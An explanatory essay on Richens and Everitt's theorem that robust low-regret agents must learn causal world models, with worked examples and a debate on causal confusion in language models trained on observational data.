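Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, ask whether a sufficiently robust system must have causal knowledge. They consider an agent that observes some variables and makes one decision. Its utility depends on both the decision and the environment. For example, a classifier could earn utility for correct answers. The agent's regret is the difference between the best possible average utility and its own.

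The shifts in the theorem are local interventions, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, for instance by fixing it, adding a constant or swapping its values. The theorem also allows mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random. If we know the agent's best decision rule for every such mixture, then for almost all environments we can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility, including variables the agent never observes.

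The proof uses the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes. Suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that animal and landscape match in 90% of cases. An agent must guess the animal without seeing the picture. With probability p, somebody lays turf, and otherwise somebody puts a camel in the picture. If the landscape influences the animal, turf brings a cow in 90% of cases, and the best guess changes from camel to cow when 0.9p exceeds 0.5, at about p = 0.56. If the landscape has no influence on the animal, turf leaves the probability of a cow at 50%, and "cow" is never the better guess. The value of p at which the best guess changes therefore reveals the effect of landscape on animal.

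Richens and Everitt extend this to agents with a small regret. The reconstructed probabilities are then approximate, with an error roughly proportional to the regret, and weak arrows may be missing. They also prove the reverse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret. The theorems assume that

- the agent's decision does not change the environment
- the best decision depends on something the agent cannot observe
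- the list of variables includes all common causes, and each variable has finitely many values.

The result covers less of domain generalisation than the paper's title suggests, because it concerns regret, which compares the agent with the best rule for each domain. Domain generalisation usually aims instead for low error in the worst domain. In Colored MNIST, the shape rule has the highest worst-case accuracy, but each domain has a colour rule that does better, so the shape rule's regret is 15 percentage points in the first training domain, 5 in the second and 15 in the test domain. A network that uses only shape is robust in the worst-case sense but contains no information about the arrow between label and colour.

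To have low regret in every domain, an agent must know which shift has occurred or have data from the new domain. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. She knows about the treatment and must work out how it affects diseases and symptoms without first experimenting on the ward.

The theorem is most useful as a limit on what training data can achieve. A learning method can have low regret under all these shifts only if its training data determine the causal graph. Data on a label and a feature from a single domain do not determine the direction of the arrow between them, so without further assumptions no method can have low regret under every shift in the two. This holds for networks of any size. But it assumes robustness to a very large set of shifts, and Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer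 of them to need a less complete causal model.

### Causal confusion

The theorem does not cover decisions that change the environment, which are the subject of a debate among AI safety researchers. A model is causally confused if it is wrong about what causes what. Suppose people wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun shines, and a model is trained on data about clothes and purchases but not the weather. Of the people in shorts, 90% buy ice cream on sunny days and 25% on other days. Someone in shorts therefore buys ice cream with probability 77% in a place where 80% of those in shorts are out in the sun, and 38% in a place where 20% are. Trained on data from many places, the model would learn an average that is right only where the weather is average. If somebody used the model to decide how to sell more ice cream, it might recommend handing out shorts, even though wearing shorts doesn't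 cause people to buy ice cream.

Some researchers expect this problem to persist in large models trained to predict a fixed collection of data. Such models learn from what other people did, but their own actions are interventions whose effects the data do not show. More data of the same kind would therefore not help. Further training after deployment might not help either, if it only replaces the old misleading correlations with the ones that hold in the new setting.

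Others find this too pessimistic. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about causes, including textbooks and reports of experiments, and most people also learn science by reading rather than by running experiments. A large network may infer the weather from other clues, such as mentions of sunscreen. It can also learn both the misleading correlation and the causal relation, and use whichever suits the question. A true causal account explains many observations at once, so training a model to predict better may favour it over many separate correlations.

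Sceptics accept that models will learn to use causal language, but doubt that they will apply it reliably in unfamiliar situations. They also argue that even if a model detects signs of a hidden variable, confirming which variable it is requires domain labels or an experiment.

The optimists' strongest argument is the one about reading, because the original worry depends on the training data being purely observational. Text that reports experiments is not purely observational, and a model trained on it can learn that wearing shorts does not cause a desire for ice cream. The sceptics' reply is strongest where the relevant causal fact has not been written down. If one hospital sends its sickest patients to a particular scanner and no record mentions it, a model cannot learn from text that the scanner's mark on the image is not a sign of disease.
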